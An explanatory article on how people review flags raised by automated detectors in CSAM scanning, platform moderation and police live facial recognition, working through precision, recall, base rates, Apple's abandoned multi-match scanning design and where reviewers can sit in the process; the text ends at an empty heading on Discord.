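# Human review of automated flags in surveillance and content moderation

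## What human review of automated flags is

In human review of automated flags, a person checks what an automated system, called the detector, has picked out, either before anyone acts on it or, in some systems, afterwards. Platforms use it for posts and images, police forces for faces in a street, and AI companies for conversations. A flag is the detector's signal that an item, a person or an account may be a target of the search. The reviewer examines the flag and confirms or rejects it.

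Organisations use automated detectors to select material for human review because there is too much for people to check it all. Machines now make most content moderation decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, published by the Oversight Board, an independent body of human rights experts that rules on disputed decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. People see only a small fraction of the material, and the organisations that run the detectors present this human review as the safeguard against the detectors' mistakes.

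### One photograph, from upload to appeal

Suppose a parent uploads a holiday photograph of a child on a beach to a company that searches uploads for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), a critique of message scanning by fourteen security researchers, describes how such a search works. First, a clearing house for abuse reports gives the company a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. The clearing house is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain. The company may also use a model trained to recognise abuse images in general. The beach photograph is new, so it matches nothing on the list, but the model still gives it a score. If the score reaches the threshold the company has set, the detector raises a flag.

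The flag goes into a queue, where it may wait behind others. Google offers outside companies a classifier for sorting such queues, which OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers describes as assigning each image a review priority. Eventually a reviewer opens the photograph, sees a beach and rejects the flag. This closes the case, but a stranger has still looked at a family picture.

If a reviewer confirms the flag, the company may remove the picture and penalise the account, and it reports the case to NCMEC, which may forward it to police in any country. The parent can then ask for a second decision if the company offers an appeal. According to Google's *What is CSAM?*, classifiers on Google's own services find material nobody has seen before, specialist teams confirm it, and Google then reports it.

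Real systems often skip human review at one or more stages. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* points out that platforms send many reports to NCMEC without anyone at the platform reviewing them, typically when a file matches known imagery. Appeals can also be decided automatically. In a 2023 case about footage of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, the Oversight Board found that Meta's system had removed the post and then rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, with no human review at either stage.

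### Three kinds of detector

A hash match compares a file's computed fingerprint, its hash, with a list of fingerprints. NCMEC's *Briefly* distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files, from perceptual hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which give similar values to pictures that look alike and so still match after resizing or re-encoding. Google has estimated that about 90% of the imagery it reports is already known in this way. Hash matching cannot detect a picture unlike anything on the list, and errors in the list produce wrong matches. A reviewer at Meta once added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to one of the company's banks of forbidden images by mistake, and the system, matching as designed, took down copies across the platform. Of the 215 appeals the Oversight Board counted, 98% succeeded, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up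 the case.

Classifiers learn from examples of harmful and harmless material and score new material by its resemblance to them. They can find images nobody has catalogued, but they can misread context. One of Meta's nudity classifiers removed an Instagram picture from a Brazilian breast-cancer campaign, although the company's rules allowed nudity for medical purposes and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta later improved how its system recognizes such signals. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 pieces of content to human review that the system would previously have removed.

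Like hash matching, face comparison needs a list, in this case a watchlist of wanted people. Software turns each face on a street camera into a numerical template, compares it with the templates on the watchlist and raises an alert when the similarity is high enough. An officer then compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, calls this step adjudication. On 9 January 2026 London's police ran cameras for two and a half hours in Croydon against a watchlist of 17,909 entries. About 7,720 faces passed the cameras. The system raised nine alerts, eight correct and one false, and officers made six arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The force classed the false alert as "confirmed", which in the College's vocabulary means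 that an officer had already approached the person, so adjudication had apparently failed to catch the mistake.

### The measures, on 1,000 items

Arguments about review rely on a few measures that are easy to confuse. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Real targets | Harmless items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 956 | 960 |
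| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all examined items that are real targets, 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 24 of 980, or about 2.4%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 16 of 40, or 40%. Recall and the false-positive rate also apply to reviewers, with "confirms" in place of "flags". For reviewers, precision is the share of confirmed flags that are right.

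The same 24 mistakes make up 2.4% of the harmless items and 60% of the flags, and people call both figures "false positives". These two meanings led to very different estimates in a dispute in Brussels. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, reports that the European Commission assumed 10% false positives in an internal paper of 2022 and took this to mean 10% of a million true positives, or 100,000 false flags. EDRi calls this a miscalculation and says the false flags would be 10% of all private messages, or a billion a day. The Commission's calculation is roughly right if about 10% of flags are wrong (a precision of about 90%), while EDRi's is roughly right if the detector flags 10% of all harmless messages, which would make it a very bad detector.

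Police use another denominator for their false alert rate, dividing false alerts by the number of people who walk past, wanted or not. Few people in a crowd are wanted, so including them hardly changes the rate. But because the rate is a share of passers-by rather than of alerts, a tiny false alert rate doesn't measure how many alerts are right.

The threshold is the score, or the number of matches, at which the detector raises a flag. Lowering it catches more targets but also flags more harmless items. College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) warns forces against chasing recall because they may end up with more false alerts than they can manage. Meta lowered its thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza at the start of the war in 2023. It missed less violating material, but the Oversight Board found that it also removed a great deal of harmless content about the conflict.

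### What a reviewer cannot recover

A reviewer who sees only flagged items can remove false positives but cannot find missed targets. A reviewer who never errs would remove all 24 false flags from the 40 in the table, raising precision from 40% to 100%. Recall would stay at 80%, because the four missed targets are among the 960 items that were not flagged.

Ordinary reviewers make things slightly worse on that side. Say that two of the 16 flagged targets wait in the queue until it is too late to act, and that the reviewer wrongly rejects one of the other 14. Thirteen of the original 20 remain. The share of all real targets that the detector flags, a reviewer reaches in time and the reviewer correctly confirms is the end-to-end recall, and it is a product:

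end-to-end recall = detector's recall × share of flagged targets reviewed in time × reviewer's recall

Here that gives 0.80 × 14/16 × 13/14 = 0.65. No factor can exceed one, so reviewing flags alone cannot raise the result above the detector's own 80%. If the same reviewer wrongly confirms two of the 24 harmless items, 13 of the 15 confirmed flags are right, a precision of 87%. Review has greatly improved precision, but the system as a whole misses seven of the 20 targets.

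Missed targets also leave no trace in the records. The Metropolitan Police's table of deployments has columns for true alerts, false alerts and arrests, but none for wanted people who walked by unnoticed, because nobody knows how many there were. A force can measure recall only by putting its own officers on a test watchlist, sending them through the crowd and counting the alerts. Without such a test, even a striking result is hard to interpret. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch, reports that British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. The officers checking alerts had no way to tell whether the system had missed people on the watchlist or none had passed the cameras.

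Platforms find out about items their automated systems missed mainly through complaints from users and outside organisations. Meta left up a Polish Facebook post that used coded language about "curtains that hang themselves" to urge transgender people towards suicide, until the Oversight Board overruled it. The Board blamed enforcement, particularly the automated systems that missed the cues and also determine which posts reviewers see first.

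Review can still improve recall indirectly. An operator with enough reviewers can set a lower threshold, because they will weed out the extra false flags. Abelson and colleagues argue that without human screening, a threshold high enough to keep the number of flags manageable would miss most of the serious cases.

### Who relies on review, and who doubts it

Child-safety organisations base much of their case for scanning on layers of checking. ECLAG is a coalition that campaigns for an EU law against child sexual abuse online. Its *Fact-check* argues that companies first tune detectors to very high precision. If the material is not already known, the company's own reviewers then check it, followed by trained analysts at NCMEC or at a future EU Centre. ECLAG considers it "highly unlikely" that both would misread an image. The case also rests on the view that each undetected image keeps circulating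 and that a child in it may still be in danger. In March 2026 ECLAG and DOT Europe (2026) called voluntary detection "a foundational layer of protection for children online".

In *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*, the technical director of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs its own image-detection service, writes that radar guns, airport scanners and sniffer dogs all produce false positives, but society keeps them and builds procedures so that the errors do not harm innocent people. He says critics of scanning demand an "acceptable" number of errors but never say what it is. He adds that people made the same predictions of disaster about PhotoDNA years ago, and they did not come true.

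EDRi answers ECLAG with the records of the Irish police. Of 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, officers marked 471, or 11%, as not child abuse material, and gave "children playing on a beach" as an example. They marked 852 as abuse material, and most of the others fell into categories such as undetermined age or an untraceable internet address. The layers, as they ran in 2020, therefore let several hundred harmless cases through to the police, who then kept the personal data of people they had cleared. The figures don't include how many of the 471 anyone had looked at before they reached Ireland, so they are weak evidence of how often two careful analysts misread a picture.

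EDRi objects to the scale of the review required. People in the EU exchange some 10 billion messages a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.001% would send 100,000 harmless messages to reviewers daily. Britain's National Crime Agency needs 200 staff to triage that many NCMEC alerts in a year. The daily estimate overstates the load for image detectors, since many of those messages contain no image, but it applies to any system that scans text for signs of grooming. The Canadian Centre asks what such estimates are based on, since the critics themselves say nobody has openly evaluated the detectors. That's a fair question, but it also applies to the precision figures the Commission relied on, which EDRi notes came from industry without independent validation.

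The two camps also disagree about what counts as harm to privacy. For ECLAG, an innocent person is harmed when a wrong report reaches the authorities, and review prevents that. For many security researchers, the harm occurs as soon as a stranger opens the picture, so more review means more harm. In December 2026, about 600 of them signed an open letter against scanning private messages in general. According to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, they warned that an error rate of a few percent would expose the data of millions of people to review, possibly with long-term storage and onward sharing. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reported that they think current technology cannot reliably detect new abuse images and grooming with errors below a few percent. They want scanning limited to suspects identified by a judicial authority. The IWF's head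 of policy told TechRadar that such a limit would be a mistake given the scale of abuse.

The argument over police cameras is similar, but the error counts are much smaller. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that London's system scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none. The force presents this as proof of robust safeguards, but six of the ten false alerts still led to officers questioning someone, so the protection came largely from the conversation in the street. Eight of the ten people were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*; the force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically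 significant. Big Brother Watch (2025) objects to the three million scans themselves, which it calls mass surveillance, and better review of alerts would not resolve that objection.

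## Estimating how many flags will be right

Before turning on a detector, an operator can estimate how many flags reviewers will receive each day and what share of those flags will be right. To do this, the operator needs to know how many items the detector will examine each day, the prevalence of real targets among those items, and the detector's recall and false-positive rate. When targets are rare, most flags can be wrong even at a false-positive rate of 1%.

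### Ten million items a day

A hypothetical platform examines 10 million items a day, of which one in a thousand is a real target. Its detector flags 90% of the targets and 1% of the harmless items. Each day it correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 targets and wrongly flags 99,900 of the 9,990,000 harmless items. Reviewers therefore receive 108,900 flags a day, and about 8% of them are right.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence, starting from its probability before. Here the hypothesis is that an item is a target, and the evidence is a flag. The rule gives the same answer as the count, without needing the volume:

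precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all items that are flagged targets, 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.0009. The denominator adds the share that are flagged harmless items, 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999, for a total of 0.01089. Dividing 0.0009 by 0.01089 gives 0.083, the share of flagged items that are targets.

The rule is easier to apply using odds when a second check follows the first. Before the detector runs, the odds that an item is a target are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false-positive rate, 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, which makes them 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. The flag is strong evidence, but targets are so rare that the item is still probably harmless.

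Now suppose the reviewers confirm 90% of the real targets they see and 5% of the harmless items. They confirm 8,100 of the 9,000 correct flags and 4,995 of the 99,900 wrong ones. The odds that a flag is correct rise by a further factor of 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 once a reviewer confirms it, to about 1.6 to 1, and precision rises from 8% to 62%. Recall for the detector and reviewers together falls to 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, provided the reviewers reach every flag in time. At half a minute per flag, that would take about 900 hours of work a day. The platform misses 1,900 targets a day, 1,000 because the detector never flagged them and 900 because a reviewer rejected them. It also acts wrongly on 4,995 harmless items a day, or about 1.8 million a year.

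The 5% must be the reviewers' error rate on harmless items that the detector flagged. Those items are often harder to judge than average, because machines and people tend to misjudge the same pictures. If the reviewers wrongly confirm 10% of them, precision after review is only 45%.

The next table changes the prevalence and the detector's false-positive rate, and keeps everything else as before.

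| Prevalence | Detector's false-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision of flags | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% | 62% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 9,000 | 999 | 90% | 99% |

If targets become ten times rarer, precision after review drops from 62% to 14% with the same detector and reviewers. Better recall hardly helps, since a detector that flagged every target would raise the precision of flags only from 8.3% to 9.1%. As a rule of thumb, most flags are right only if the false-positive rate is lower than the prevalence.

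Prevalence is often the input that operators know least well. They can have people label a random sample of all items, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten targets, and could easily contain five or fifteen by chance. Prevalence also changes with events, places and the kind of material. It is therefore safer to run the calculation over a range of prevalence values.

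The number of wrong flags is much easier to predict, since almost all items are harmless. An estimate such as EDRi's 100,000 wrong flags a day is enough to plan staffing, but it doesn't determine precision, the share of flags that are right. If the detector also raised 1,000 correct flags a day, about 1% of all flags would be right, and if it raised 900,000, 90% would be. Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024), a briefing by a non-profit that promotes an open internet, argues that scanning is not technically feasible if it produces more errors than the police can process. It also predicts higher error rates for new abuse images than for known ones, and the highest for text analysis that looks for grooming. An operator that runs all three kinds of detector needs a separate estimate for each, because an average would hide how inaccurate the worst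 one is.

### Police cameras with similar error rates

The same calculation works with real numbers from live face recognition. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces and received 2,077 alerts, ten of which were false. The force publicises the false alerts as 0.0003% of faces scanned, but they were 0.5% of alerts, so 99.5% of alerts were right.

British Transport Police, the force for Britain's railways, had almost the same false alert rate per face in the first months of the trial it began in February 2026. But its only alert was wrong, according to the count Big Brother Watch took from the newspaper Metro.

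Western Australia's police trialled live facial recognition from June to October 2026. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives a final count of 1,380,882 faces scanned and 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. An earlier update gave 905,000 faces and 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. In Essex, England, 38 deployments produced 61 alerts, one of them incorrect, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025).

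| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 3.2 | 99.5% |
| Essex Police | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 2.6 | 98.4% |
| Western Australia Police Force | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 6.5 | 96.9% |
| British Transport Police | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | about 3 | 0% |

The two London forces use closely related software from the Japanese company NEC. British Transport Police uses the NeoFace M40 algorithm (British Transport Police, 2026), and the Metropolitan Police also uses NeoFace. The forces differ in how often someone on the watchlist walks past and the software recognises them. The Metropolitan Police got a correct alert for about every 1,500 faces. At that rate, 330,000 faces would have produced about 217 correct alerts, so chance does not explain why British Transport Police got none.

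The watchlist may explain part of the gap. London's street cameras search for about 17,000 people, mainly from custody photographs, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Transport for London, which runs the Underground, says the railway trial's list covers people linked to serious and high-harm offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. Perhaps few people on such a list pass through a given station on a given day. But the counts would be the same if the system missed many listed people on crowded concourses.

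From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran a trial in Croydon, south London, using cameras fixed to lampposts and buildings. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert, and officers made 173 arrests, according to the force's own results, reported in Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the railway trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces by the end of September 2026. That trial also produced one false match, but it led to no arrests directly from face recognition and cost £320,000. The Metropolitan Police had chosen Croydon for its high crime rates, and more than 60% of the people arrested there had committed their offences in the borough.

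Differences this large also appear within one force. In late July 2026 the Metropolitan Police ran cameras at Oxford Circus, in the main shopping district, and four days later in Deptford, with the same threshold and watchlists of about 18,000 entries. The cameras generated 12 alerts from about 50,000 faces at Oxford Circus and seven from about 2,900 in Deptford, so the alert rate in Deptford was roughly ten times as high. In Western Australia, three deployments at the Perth Royal Show, an annual fair, generated one alert per 15,000 faces, compared with one per 4,200 in the rest of the trial. A force that applies the precision it measured on a busy high street to a fairground will overestimate the share of alerts that are correct.

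Some of these comparisons rest on very few events. One false alert in 330,000 faces is compatible with a long-run rate between about one in 13 million and one in 60,000. The Western Australian rate is twice London's, but these rates come from only nine and ten false alerts, so the difference could be chance. The railway trial's precision of 0% comes from a single alert, so it is useless as a forecast. The trial's lack of correct alerts over hundreds of thousands of faces is much better evidence.

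Targets are similarly rare on the invented platform, with one in every 1,000 items, and on the streets of London, with one recognised for every 1,500 faces. But precision is 8% on the platform and 99.5% in London, because London's false-positive rate is about 3,000 times lower. According to the local news site SE Londoner, false alerts fell from 87.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

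Official guidance would permit a much worse result. The College of Policing advises that false alerts should be no more than 0.1% of passers-by in most scenarios. Over the Metropolitan Police's 3.1 million faces, a rate of exactly 0.1% would have meant about 3,150 false alerts and 2,067 correct ones, so a force could meet the guideline with a precision of only 40%. This is a good reason for police to publish false alerts both as a share of scans and as a share of alerts, along with the interventions that followed, as the Eurasia Review opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* (2026) proposes.

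### Who decides that an alert was right

The accuracy of a precision figure depends on the labels used to calculate it. For street cameras, those labels come from the police, so the people who act on alerts also produce the figures the public uses to judge them. In London, officers determined that the ten alerts were incorrect. In Western Australia, officers assess the alert and speak to the person to verify it, and the force reviews the incorrect alerts again after the deployment.

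When officers stop someone, they can ask for identity documents, which are better evidence than a second look at a photograph. Documents don't always settle the matter quickly, though. According to SE Londoner, Shaun Thompson, whom London's cameras wrongly identified in February 2024, showed officers several identity documents, but they still held him for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest.

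Some alerts count as correct without any such check. The Metropolitan Police record for 2026 lists about 2,880 alerts up to 16 October, of which the force classed 17 as false. The total is approximate because a few rows don't add up. These figures give a precision of about 99.4%, close to the previous year's. About 50 of the alerts appear as "true" but "unconfirmed", which suggests that officers accepted the match without establishing who the person was. If all 50 were wrong, precision would be nearly 98%.

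The force classed all 17 false alerts in the same record as "confirmed" and none as "unconfirmed". Taken literally, this means that in more than nine months no officer rejected a false alert from the images alone, before anyone approached the person. In the previous year officers had left four of ten wrongly flagged people alone, so the 2026 pattern may reflect how the force records alerts. If it doesn't, the high precision is due entirely to the software and its threshold, not to the officers' check of the images.

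A correct alert means only that the person is on the watchlist, whether or not the police have any reason to arrest them. The Metropolitan Police's list includes people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders whose conditions officers want to check. In January 2026 its cameras raised 200 alerts, 198 of them correct by the force's count. Officers made 112 arrests and recorded 23 other outcomes, and 65 alerts ended in no action. In Western Australia, half of the 292 alerts led officers to registered sex offenders. Big Brother Watch complained to the BBC that most people flagged in London were not wanted for arrest, and the year's totals, 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts, are consistent with that. An alert can be correct without leading to an arrest. Estimating how often flags lead to arrests therefore requires a separate calculation, which counts a flag as right only if the person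 is wanted for arrest.

### Waiting for several matches

An operator can also reduce wrong flags by waiting until an account has several matches before anyone reviews them. Apple planned to do this in 2021 for photographs being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, but later abandoned the plan. The design in Apple (2021) shows how well the method can work in theory and what assumptions it requires.

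The user's phone would have computed a perceptual hash called NeuralHash for each photograph and compared it with an encrypted list of hashes of known CSAM. The list would contain only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different jurisdictions. The phone would then attach the encrypted result to the upload. Neither the phone nor Apple could read the results until the account had passed a threshold of matches, initially 30. Apple's servers could then open the matching results, each of which would contain a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy of the picture. Apple would check these copies against the list again using a second, independent perceptual hash. A reviewer would see the copies only if they matched again, and Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC only if the reviewer confirmed that they showed abuse.

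Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that were not CSAM and found three false matches. It found none in a further test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. Apple then assumed a higher rate of one false match in a million. It described this margin as two orders of magnitude, though the assumed rate is about 33 times the measured one. Apple chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

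Suppose an innocent user has n photographs, and each has a chance p of a false match, independently of the others. The expected number of false matches is λ = n × p. For rare events, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of reaching a threshold of t matches:

P(at least t false matches) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(t−1)/(t−1)!)

For a library of 100,000 photographs and p of one in a million, λ is 0.1. If one match were enough for a flag, the chance of a wrong flag would be 9.5%. Requiring three matches lowers it to about 1 in 6,500, and requiring five lowers it to 1 in 13 million. Requiring eight would meet Apple's target, and requiring 30 lowers the chance to about 3 in 10^63.

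Apple needed a threshold of 30 matches because it also assumed a photo library larger than any that existed. It didn't publish the size it assumed. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on a security blog, notes that the size can be calculated from the other figures but doesn't do the calculation. Solving the formula for a one-in-a-trillion chance at 30 matches gives a λ of about 6, which means a library of about six million photos.

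Suppose one account in a million holds a large collection of known abuse images, and the system flags half of those accounts. By Bayes' rule, correctly flagged accounts then outnumber wrongly flagged ones by 500,000 to one, even though the targets are 1,000 times rarer than on the invented platform.

The 30-match threshold lowers recall. An account with 29 known images would stay below it, and Apple described its aim as finding collections. Because NeuralHash could miss some known images, an account might need more than 30 to reach the threshold. If NeuralHash recognised 90% of known images, an account with exactly 30 of them would reach 30 matches only about 4% of the time, since 0.90^30 is about 0.04.

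Waiting for several matches works only when the expected number of false matches per person is far below the threshold. At the invented platform's false-positive rate of 1%, an innocent person with 10,000 items would get about 100 wrong flags, so a threshold of 30 would catch nearly everyone with that many items.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that pictures match independently. People take bursts of nearly identical pictures, and a perceptual hash is meant to give similar pictures similar values. If one picture in a burst falsely matches an entry on the list, the others may well match too. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an innocent user has a single burst of 30 pictures that either all match or all fail to match. The chance of 30 false matches is then the same as the chance of one, which is one in a million, or a million times Apple's target. If every innocent account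 contained one such burst, precision in the population above would fall from almost 100% to 33%.

Matches can also cluster without any bursts. If one user in 100,000 mostly takes a kind of picture on which the hash errs once in 1,000, such a user with 100,000 photographs would collect about 100 false matches and almost certainly cross the threshold. A test on 100 million photographs drawn at random from all users would include about 1,000 from this group and produce about one extra false match, so Apple's result of three is compatible with such a group. A larger safety margin on the average rate doesn't solve this, because the errors are concentrated in a few users.

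Apple's published tests are little help here. In *Revisiting First Impressions*, the privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis pointed out that nobody outside Apple knew what the 100 million photographs showed, and that NeuralHash might not treat every kind of picture alike. She also noted that the error rate depends on the size of the list, which Apple had not disclosed. To test the claim about accounts, Apple would have needed to run whole photo libraries through the system and count the matches in each.

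The second hash could remove much of this added risk. If it also wrongly matched a burst only once in a million, and independently of NeuralHash, the combined chance would return to one in a trillion. But both hashes are based on visual resemblance, so if one wrongly matches a burst, the other is probably more likely than usual to do so too. The calculation also covers only accidental matches. Educated Guesswork explains that someone who knew a hash on the list could make harmless pictures to match it, and that the second hash would help only while it stayed secret.

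Apple's last protection was the reviewer, who would see that the pictures were not CSAM and file no report. This check works even if NeuralHash's errors aren't independent, and thirty ordinary beach pictures are easy to clear. But the reviewer would have to look at the family's pictures first, and if errors cluster, that would happen far more often than once in a trillion accounts.

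## Deciding where the reviewer stands and what the law requires

An operator that expects 108,900 flags a day must decide how to treat flagged items that no one has reviewed yet. It can leave an item alone until a reviewer confirms the flag. It can also restrict the item at once and then have reviewers check every flag, only the flags people complain about, or only a sample. The choice determines who is harmed by delays and mistakes, and European and British law rule out some of these options for serious decisions.

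### Four positions for the reviewer

If reviewers check every flag before anyone acts, people whose harmless material is flagged lose nothing while they wait, and they are harmed only if the reviewer also makes a mistake. The delay harms the victims of the real targets, such as the child in an abuse image that strangers keep sharing. Review before action suits measures that are hard to undo, such as a report to the police, a stop in the street, or the closure of an account that holds years of email.

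Review before action works badly when harm spreads fast. After the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook said it had removed 1.5 million copies of the gunman's video within 24 hours, blocking more than 1.2 million of them during upload. If each copy had waited for a reviewer, people would have watched and shared it in the meantime. Under provisional action, the operator restricts an item at once, and a reviewer then confirms or lifts the restriction. This protects victims during the wait, but it also restricts people's harmless material until a reviewer clears it. That tradeoff is fair if the restriction is mild and fully reversible, such as hiding a post for an hour.

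Reviewing flags only on appeal shifts most of the work from the operator to the wrongly flagged person, who has to notice the restriction, find the form and argue the case. Many won't bother, and some can't get through. The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*, which relays BBC reporting, describes people who said Meta had wrongly banned them over alleged child sexual abuse violations and that reaching a human reviewer often required Meta Verified, a paid subscription. More than 36,000 people signed a petition. Meta denied a wider problem and said it uses both AI and human oversight. Appeals work for spam and other cases where a mistake does little harm, but they are a poor sole safeguard when someone is accused of child abuse.

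Reviewing a sample helps later users, because the operator learns how often the detector errs and can raise the threshold or switch the detector off. It does almost nothing for the person in any particular case. Sampling also suits spam filtering and any system that the operator suspects has a fault.

The invented platform from the previous section shows how much the four positions differ. Its detector flags 9,000 targets and 99,900 harmless items a day, and its reviewers confirm 90% of the targets and 5% of the harmless items they see. Suppose also that people appeal 10% of restrictions on harmless items and 2% of restrictions on real targets, and that a sample covers 1% of flags.

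| Position | Flags reviewed a day | Harmless items restricted before review | Harmless items still restricted afterwards | Flagged targets left up during the wait | Flagged targets up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any action | 108,900 | 0 | 4,995 | 9,000 | 900 |
| After provisional action | 108,900 | 99,900 | 4,995 | 0 | 900 |
| On appeal only | 10,170 | 99,900 | about 90,400 | 0 | 18 |
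| On a 1% sample | 1,089 | 99,900 | about 98,950 | 0 | 9 |

At half a minute per flag, reviewing only appealed flags takes about 85 hours of work a day, compared with about 900 hours for reviewing every flag. It also leaves very few targets up, because reviewers have little chance to reject a correct flag. An operator that counts only the abuse it removes will therefore favor this approach, even though about 90,000 harmless items a day stay blocked.

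Checking everything first and checking everything afterwards differ only in what happens during the wait, and precision decides between them. Let p be the precision of the flags, H the harm of leaving one target up until a reviewer reaches it, and C the harm of restricting one harmless item for the same time. Provisional action does less harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or H ÷ C > (1 − p) ÷ p

On the platform, the right-hand side is 99,900 ÷ 9,000, or about 11, so blocking first makes sense only if a target does more than 11 times as much harm during the wait as a wrongful block. At the 99.5% precision of London's street cameras, the ratio would be about 0.005. But high precision alone doesn't justify acting first, because the formula applies only if the operator can fully reverse the restriction, and an officer can't reverse a stop in the street.

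An operator can also place the reviewer at a different point for each measure. The company could block sharing of the beach photograph as soon as the detector flags it, leave the rest of the account alone, and file a report only after a reviewer has looked at it. In the United States, the law on police searches gives companies another reason to open a file before they report it.

### A second model before the reviewer

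Operators can put another model between the detector and the reviewer. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (January 2025) that the company had begun using large language models to assess some content a second time before enforcing its rules. He estimated that one or two in ten of Meta's removals might have been mistakes.

Suppose the invented platform adds a second model that passes on 95% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones. Reviewers now receive 8,550 correct flags and 19,980 wrong ones a day. Precision before review rises from 8% to 30%, and review time falls from about 900 hours a day to 240. If the reviewers perform as before, they confirm 7,695 targets and 999 harmless items, so precision after review rises from 62% to 89%, while the whole chain's recall drops from 81% to 77%. Blocking before review now does less harm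 than waiting if a target does more than 2.3 times as much harm during the wait as a wrongful block, down from 11 times without the second model.

These results are probably too optimistic, because the harmless items that get past two models will be even harder for people to judge. If reviewers wrongly confirm 15% of them, precision after review is 72%. A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, if a hash confuses a chessboard with a forbidden picture, a model that recognises chessboards can catch the error. Pairing two perceptual hashes, as Apple's abandoned design did, helps less.

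The 450 correct flags that the second model drops each day are a new kind of loss, because no reviewer sees them. An operator can track this loss by sending reviewers a random sample of the dropped flags. It could also have the model sort the queue without closing any cases, so that no correct flag goes unseen as long as reviewers reach the end of the queue. The operator could go further and act without a reviewer when both models agree. Those decisions would be fully automated, however accurate they were, and the law treats fully automated decisions differently.

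### Extra review for selected accounts

Meta's cross-check programme gives some users more review than others. When Meta's systems or reviewers judge that a post from a listed account breaks the rules, the post stays up while more staff review it. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. In one case, a famous footballer posted intimate pictures of a woman without her consent. The pictures stayed up for more than a day, and 56 million people saw them.

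The case for extra review rests on the number of enforcement mistakes. Meta told the Oversight Board that it made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. Even at 99% accuracy, that means a million mistakes a day, and some of them will silence a journalist or a government during an emergency. Yet the Board found in its December 2022 opinion that Meta had built cross-check mainly to satisfy business interests. Decisions on listed accounts took more than five days on average, and violating posts stayed up during that time, when they could collect most of their views. The users who got the most careful review were thus also the ones whose violations reached the largest audiences, and the delay harmed other people.

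The Board advised Meta to keep a separate list for accounts that matter for human rights, and to hide posts that look severely harmful while they await extra review. In 2023, Meta agreed to adopt most of the recommendations in full or in part. It had already started a second form of cross-check that can select posts from any user, based on factors such as the topic, the likely reach and the chance of a mistake. This approach is easier to defend because it directs extra review to the posts where an error would do the most damage. For example, an ordinary user whose family picture triggers a report to the police has more to lose than a celebrity whose post is taken down for a few hours.

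### How Discord banned people after a reviewer cleared them

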